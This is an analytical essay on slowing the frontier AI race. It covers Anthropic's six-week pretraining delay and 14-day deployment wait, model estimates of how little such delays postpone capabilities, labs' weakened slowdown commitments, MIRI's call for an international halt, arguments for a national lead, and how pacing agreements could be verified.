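Anthropic's main step was to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection for its weights than the company could provide at the time. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

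Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and some launches slipped as a result.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were moving, and some of them had held top positions in its capabilities work.
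- Whenever it trains a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that standard, since the longest gap between a leader and its nearest rival in Epoch AI's recent scores was three and a half months, and six weeks is about 40% of that. But six weeks is only about 12% of the year that MIRI asked for.

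Rivals did not stop at the same time. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay gives human control as a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but this passage is about the future and does not announce a delay.

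Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He and MIRI have different theories of what a lead is for. He hopes that responsible practices will attract staff and customers, so that competitors copy them, and says this works better when Anthropic is ahead. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always. He also thinks the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is far too low.

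Outsiders can't easily tell how much progress Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators with roughly employee-like access to Anthropic should also be able to detect one. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, since a company in a race has little reason to take senior people off capabilities work.

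### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run and not the research that leads to later ones.

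A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a new model would help Anthropic's researchers work faster than the current one does. During a delay of *d* days they have to carry on with the current model, so they lose only the extra speed. If research goes at speed *v*₀ with the current model and *v*₁ with the new one, the final delay is

*d* × (1 − *v*₀/*v*₁)

For a delay of 42 days, this gives:

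| Effect of the new model on research speed | Final delay |
|---|---|
| 6% faster | 2.4 days |
| 25% faster | 8.4 days |
| twice as fast | 21 days |
| all research stops until the new model arrives | 42 days |

If the new model made research about 6% faster, the expected delay would therefore be two to three days. This calculation is far less detailed than the AI Futures Project's own model and leaves out several things. For example, the researchers may discover better training methods while they wait. If they do, the run that starts in January would produce a better model than the November run would have, which would make up some of the lost time.

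The company can also use the chips for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning and give them time to find better methods. Anthropic's own delay has the same weakness unless it holds back that work too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that limits on pretraining would be useful, but less useful than other ways of slowing down.

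The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

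The formula also shows how a 14-day wait before using each new model can add up to a delay of more than 14 days. If each new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as the last, each wait delays research by 6.2 days, and the waits for six generations of models delay it by 37 days. Each delay is shorter than the wait because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay for "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive, and that nothing he has proposed would provide it.

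These figures don't measure how much safety work Anthropic gets done, and the estimate for the training delay also leaves out whatever the capabilities teams lose when people move to safety work. In six weeks, 100 people complete about 11.5 person-years of safety work, even if dangerous AI arrives no later. But extra staff do little for the work that Soares called serial. Serial work gets six more weeks before the next model starts training, but only two or three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive if the AI Futures Project is right.

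### Promises to slow down

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

If companies kept such a promise, a careful leader would get a longer lead and help from its rival's staff. But the company that is behind decides whether the leader is careful enough, and it has strong reasons to find fault. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. Altman's 2026 principles have no clause about ceasing to compete. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't specify who would stop or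 for how long.

The Preparedness Framework is more concrete, and OpenAI did slow down under it in August 2026. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again.

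Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. It argued, as quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

According to Time magazine, Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to delay development if its leaders both believe that it is ahead in the race and consider the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, a promise that would still apply if it fell behind. Making delay depend on a lead follows the logic of MIRI's argument that only a project with a lead has time to be slow. But MIRI said a project without a lead should get one or not build AGI, whereas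 Anthropic's policy lets it continue.

The promise also depends on Anthropic's leaders knowing that they are ahead. When the lead changes within weeks and every company has unreleased models, the leaders of several companies could each honestly believe that another company is ahead.

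## Does trying to win a lead make the race worse?

The leaders of competing AGI companies may each think that their own company is the most careful one in the race. If safety requires a lead, every developer that considers itself careful has a reason to hire faster, buy more chips and train sooner. If they all do so, AGI arrives earlier and none of them has a larger lead.

Even a developer that gains a lead this way may end up with less time. Suppose the leader will reach AGI in *T* years and its nearest rival *L* years later. Alignment researchers then have

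total time = *T* + *L*

Speeding up might add six months to the leader's *L*. But if the leader's success attracts investors and rivals copy its methods, *T* might also shrink by a year, so researchers would lose six months overall. That trade could still be worthwhile for work that requires studying a near-AGI system, because only the lead provides time for it, but it is a bad trade for the long chains of theoretical work that Soares described.

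### Yudkowsky's warning about new projects

Yudkowsky warned of part of this danger in his 2017 document on adequate projects. He wrote that if someone persuades one more rich person, organisation or government to start an AGI project, that project will almost certainly lack alignment mindset. He also thought that a failed attempt to create a single dominant, careful project could leave behind an even worse competitor.

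Yudkowsky's main example was OpenAI, whose founding he blamed for ending the advantage that Demis Hassabis was building at DeepMind. In December 2015, Elon Musk, who backed OpenAI, apparently wanted to publish the code of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky wrote that Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed".

This is Yudkowsky's interpretation, and his own document gives a reason to doubt that DeepMind's advantage would have saved anyone. DeepMind belonged to Google, and according to Yudkowsky, Google's co-founder Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was likely to object to any effort to align it. Even with a long lead, DeepMind might not have been allowed to use it for alignment.

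Yudkowsky also wrote that if he had a lot of money and wanted a serious contender to come out of OpenAI, he would probably start a separate organisation with the OpenAI researchers who passed screening. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for their own reasons. Anthropic has done a great deal of safety research, but it is also one of the companies now overtaking each other every few months. Mowshowitz objects that its attempt to set a good example while leading encourages others to race to superintelligence as well.

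### Why MIRI gave up on a safe lead

By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer expected a lead to be enough. In an online discussion that September, he said that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. He said several major governments couldn't either, unless they were willing to start a nuclear war over it. He thought the obstacle was technical, because nobody could align a system in that time that was powerful enough to stop the next developer. When someone suggested making the public afraid of AGI research, he asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be if everyone died at the end of it.

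MIRI later became more hopeful about public opinion. It began shifting towards policy and communications in mid-2023, and announced the change in early 2024. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, but after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. It thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

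Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out MIRI's research agenda for achieving one. Governments would first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, which they might want even if they doubted they would ever need it. The halt could last for decades.

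Barnett and Scher rate the danger of four possible courses:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US government project that races to lead | high | low | high | high |
| Private companies with little regulation | high | high | medium | medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | medium | low | high | medium |

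These judgements come from people who favour the first course, and they admit that a halt would be hard to achieve and isn't a complete strategy. They list seven things a US project would have to get right, including staying ahead, avoiding war, aligning its systems and preventing its leaders from seizing power. If each had an independent 80% chance, the project would succeed about one time in five. But Yudkowsky's objection to splitting an event into many steps applies here too.

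MIRI kept most of its premises from 2017. It still thinks that alignment takes a long time, that a careless developer could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and that somebody has to stop the next developer. It no longer hopes that one project could do this with a minimal aligned AGI built during its lead. In the inequality *L* > *S* + *A*, its estimate of the time needed for safety work has grown from a year or two to possibly decades, and no company or country can expect to be that far ahead.

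### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, still thought a lead could make AI development safer if a country held it. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States should get well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on alignment. If China were only a few months behind, American developers would have to rush through the period when AI was improving fastest and was hardest to control. He also thought China would be more willing to accept an agreement once it was clear that America was going to win.

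Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case. It compares a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones with a future in which they are only a few months ahead. In a close race, the company argued, developers would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. With the longer lead, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American models gained in 2028. Democracies could use that time to set rules and to negotiate safety with China from a stronger position.

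The company also argued that the followers are less careful. By 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If the nearest follower takes fewer precautions, keeping it further behind gives everyone else more time to prepare.

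Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead mainly by slowing China down, through stricter chip controls and action against distillation. This avoids some of the difficulty with racing because it increases *L* without reducing *T*. These measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How rivals would respond

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the usual reason for racing, which is that the first country to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. If China believes this, it has good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before the project succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over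 Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't realise what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. If the country has a comfortable lead, its rivals will no longer think they can win. So the lead that gives American developers the most time for safety also gives China the strongest reason to attack.

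Their argument applies best to a sudden takeoff. If AI improves gradually, China can keep up well enough to defend itself and has less reason to attack, but the United States also gains less from being first. China can respond to chip controls by making more of its own chips. Anthropic answers that China has spent heavily on chipmaking for years with limited success, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

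A lead also does nothing for safety if developers use it for something else. OpenAI used much of its lead with GPT-4 to build a business. Mowshowitz doubts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that developers will often be willing to fully "burn the lead". A government project would have less need for customers, but its generals might want to use the lead militarily.

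A national lead would not end the competition between American companies. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks these companies feel trapped mainly by each other and only secondarily by China. Supporters of a national lead therefore also need a way to make domestic companies slow down together.

### Proposals to slow everyone

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early count, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, among them several of the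 most senior people.

Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but thought the letter was too mild. He asked what use better security and oversight would be once AI was rapidly improving itself.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. By 2026 he thought models were strong enough to make extra time valuable.

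Amodei's November essay proposed a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic has itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, and connects this to pressure from investors. The difference also shows why a company would want a law, since it would fall much further behind by waiting 90 days alone than if its competitors had to wait too.

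*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed to slow it. Amodei had said that coordinated pacing could be done without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. A leader could accept that proposal more easily than a follower, which would have to stay behind for longer.

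Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking it. Hammond suggests an industry agreement with narrow exemptions that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays.

### How a shared delay replaces a lead

If every developer has to stop for a time *D*, and all of them resume together, the leader has enough time when

*L* + *D* > *S* + *A*

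Suppose the leader is two months ahead and needs nine months for safety work and two months to act on the result. Its lead is nine months too short. A shared stop of just over nine months would make up the difference without anyone getting further ahead. If the agreement also prevents anyone from building an unsafe system afterwards, the leader no longer has to prevent this itself, so *A* falls to zero. A shared stop of more than nine months would then be enough even if all the developers were level.

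The waiting period Amodei proposes is much less than a full stop, because research continues during it. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid progress by a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its computing power for such research. Under the cap, it could use the computing power this freed up to serve customers or do safety research, so it would lose less money than if those chips stood idle.

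A delay that applies only to American companies uses up the national lead. If China shares a fraction *f* of the delay, the remaining lead is

new lead = old lead − (1 − *f*) × delay

A one-year delay would turn a seven-month US lead into a five-month Chinese lead if China didn't slow down at all. If China slowed down half as much as the United States, the United States would still be a month ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect China to slow down somewhat, because it would have less to distil and steal.

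Lifland thinks superintelligence will be safe only after many years of slowdown, far more than any national lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to negotiate with China while keeping the chip controls, which can work only if China cooperates with a rival that is trying to hold it back. Nobody has good evidence on whether a growing American lead would make China more willing to agree or more desperate to catch up.

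### What developers would have to verify

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman think countries face a trust dilemma instead. Each would prefer that everyone hold back, and races only because it expects the others to. These illustrative values show the difference:

| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
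|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to us and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 50%, so inspections that make us confident the rival is holding back can be enough to end the race. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

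The values depend on how dangerous each side thinks its own AI would be. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2026 that the danger was already great enough for a company to stop alone, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. A company that expects its own AGI to be safe may still prefer to win the race.

To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to know when a company finished training a model, whether the model was significantly better than the last one, and what people and AI agents were using it for. A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, and Lifland's estimate assumes the wait would cover all of them. Amodei considers evaluators with employee-like access the key to checking any such promise.

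A cap on research needs auditors who can check how each company divides its computing power. They would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult for methods like RLHF.

An international halt would require governments to monitor chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but better methods reduce the number needed. If that number kept halving every eight months, a project that needs 64,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in four years. A long halt would therefore have to slow research into new methods too, or cover smaller and smaller groups of chips.

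Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because companies now use the same models to serve customers and to develop the next models. Inspectors may also learn ideas that a rival could use, so each country would have to prove that it had stopped without revealing its methods. The closed project that Yudkowsky described in 2017 would find this very hard, because the secrecy that protected its lead would also keep rivals from knowing whether it had stopped.
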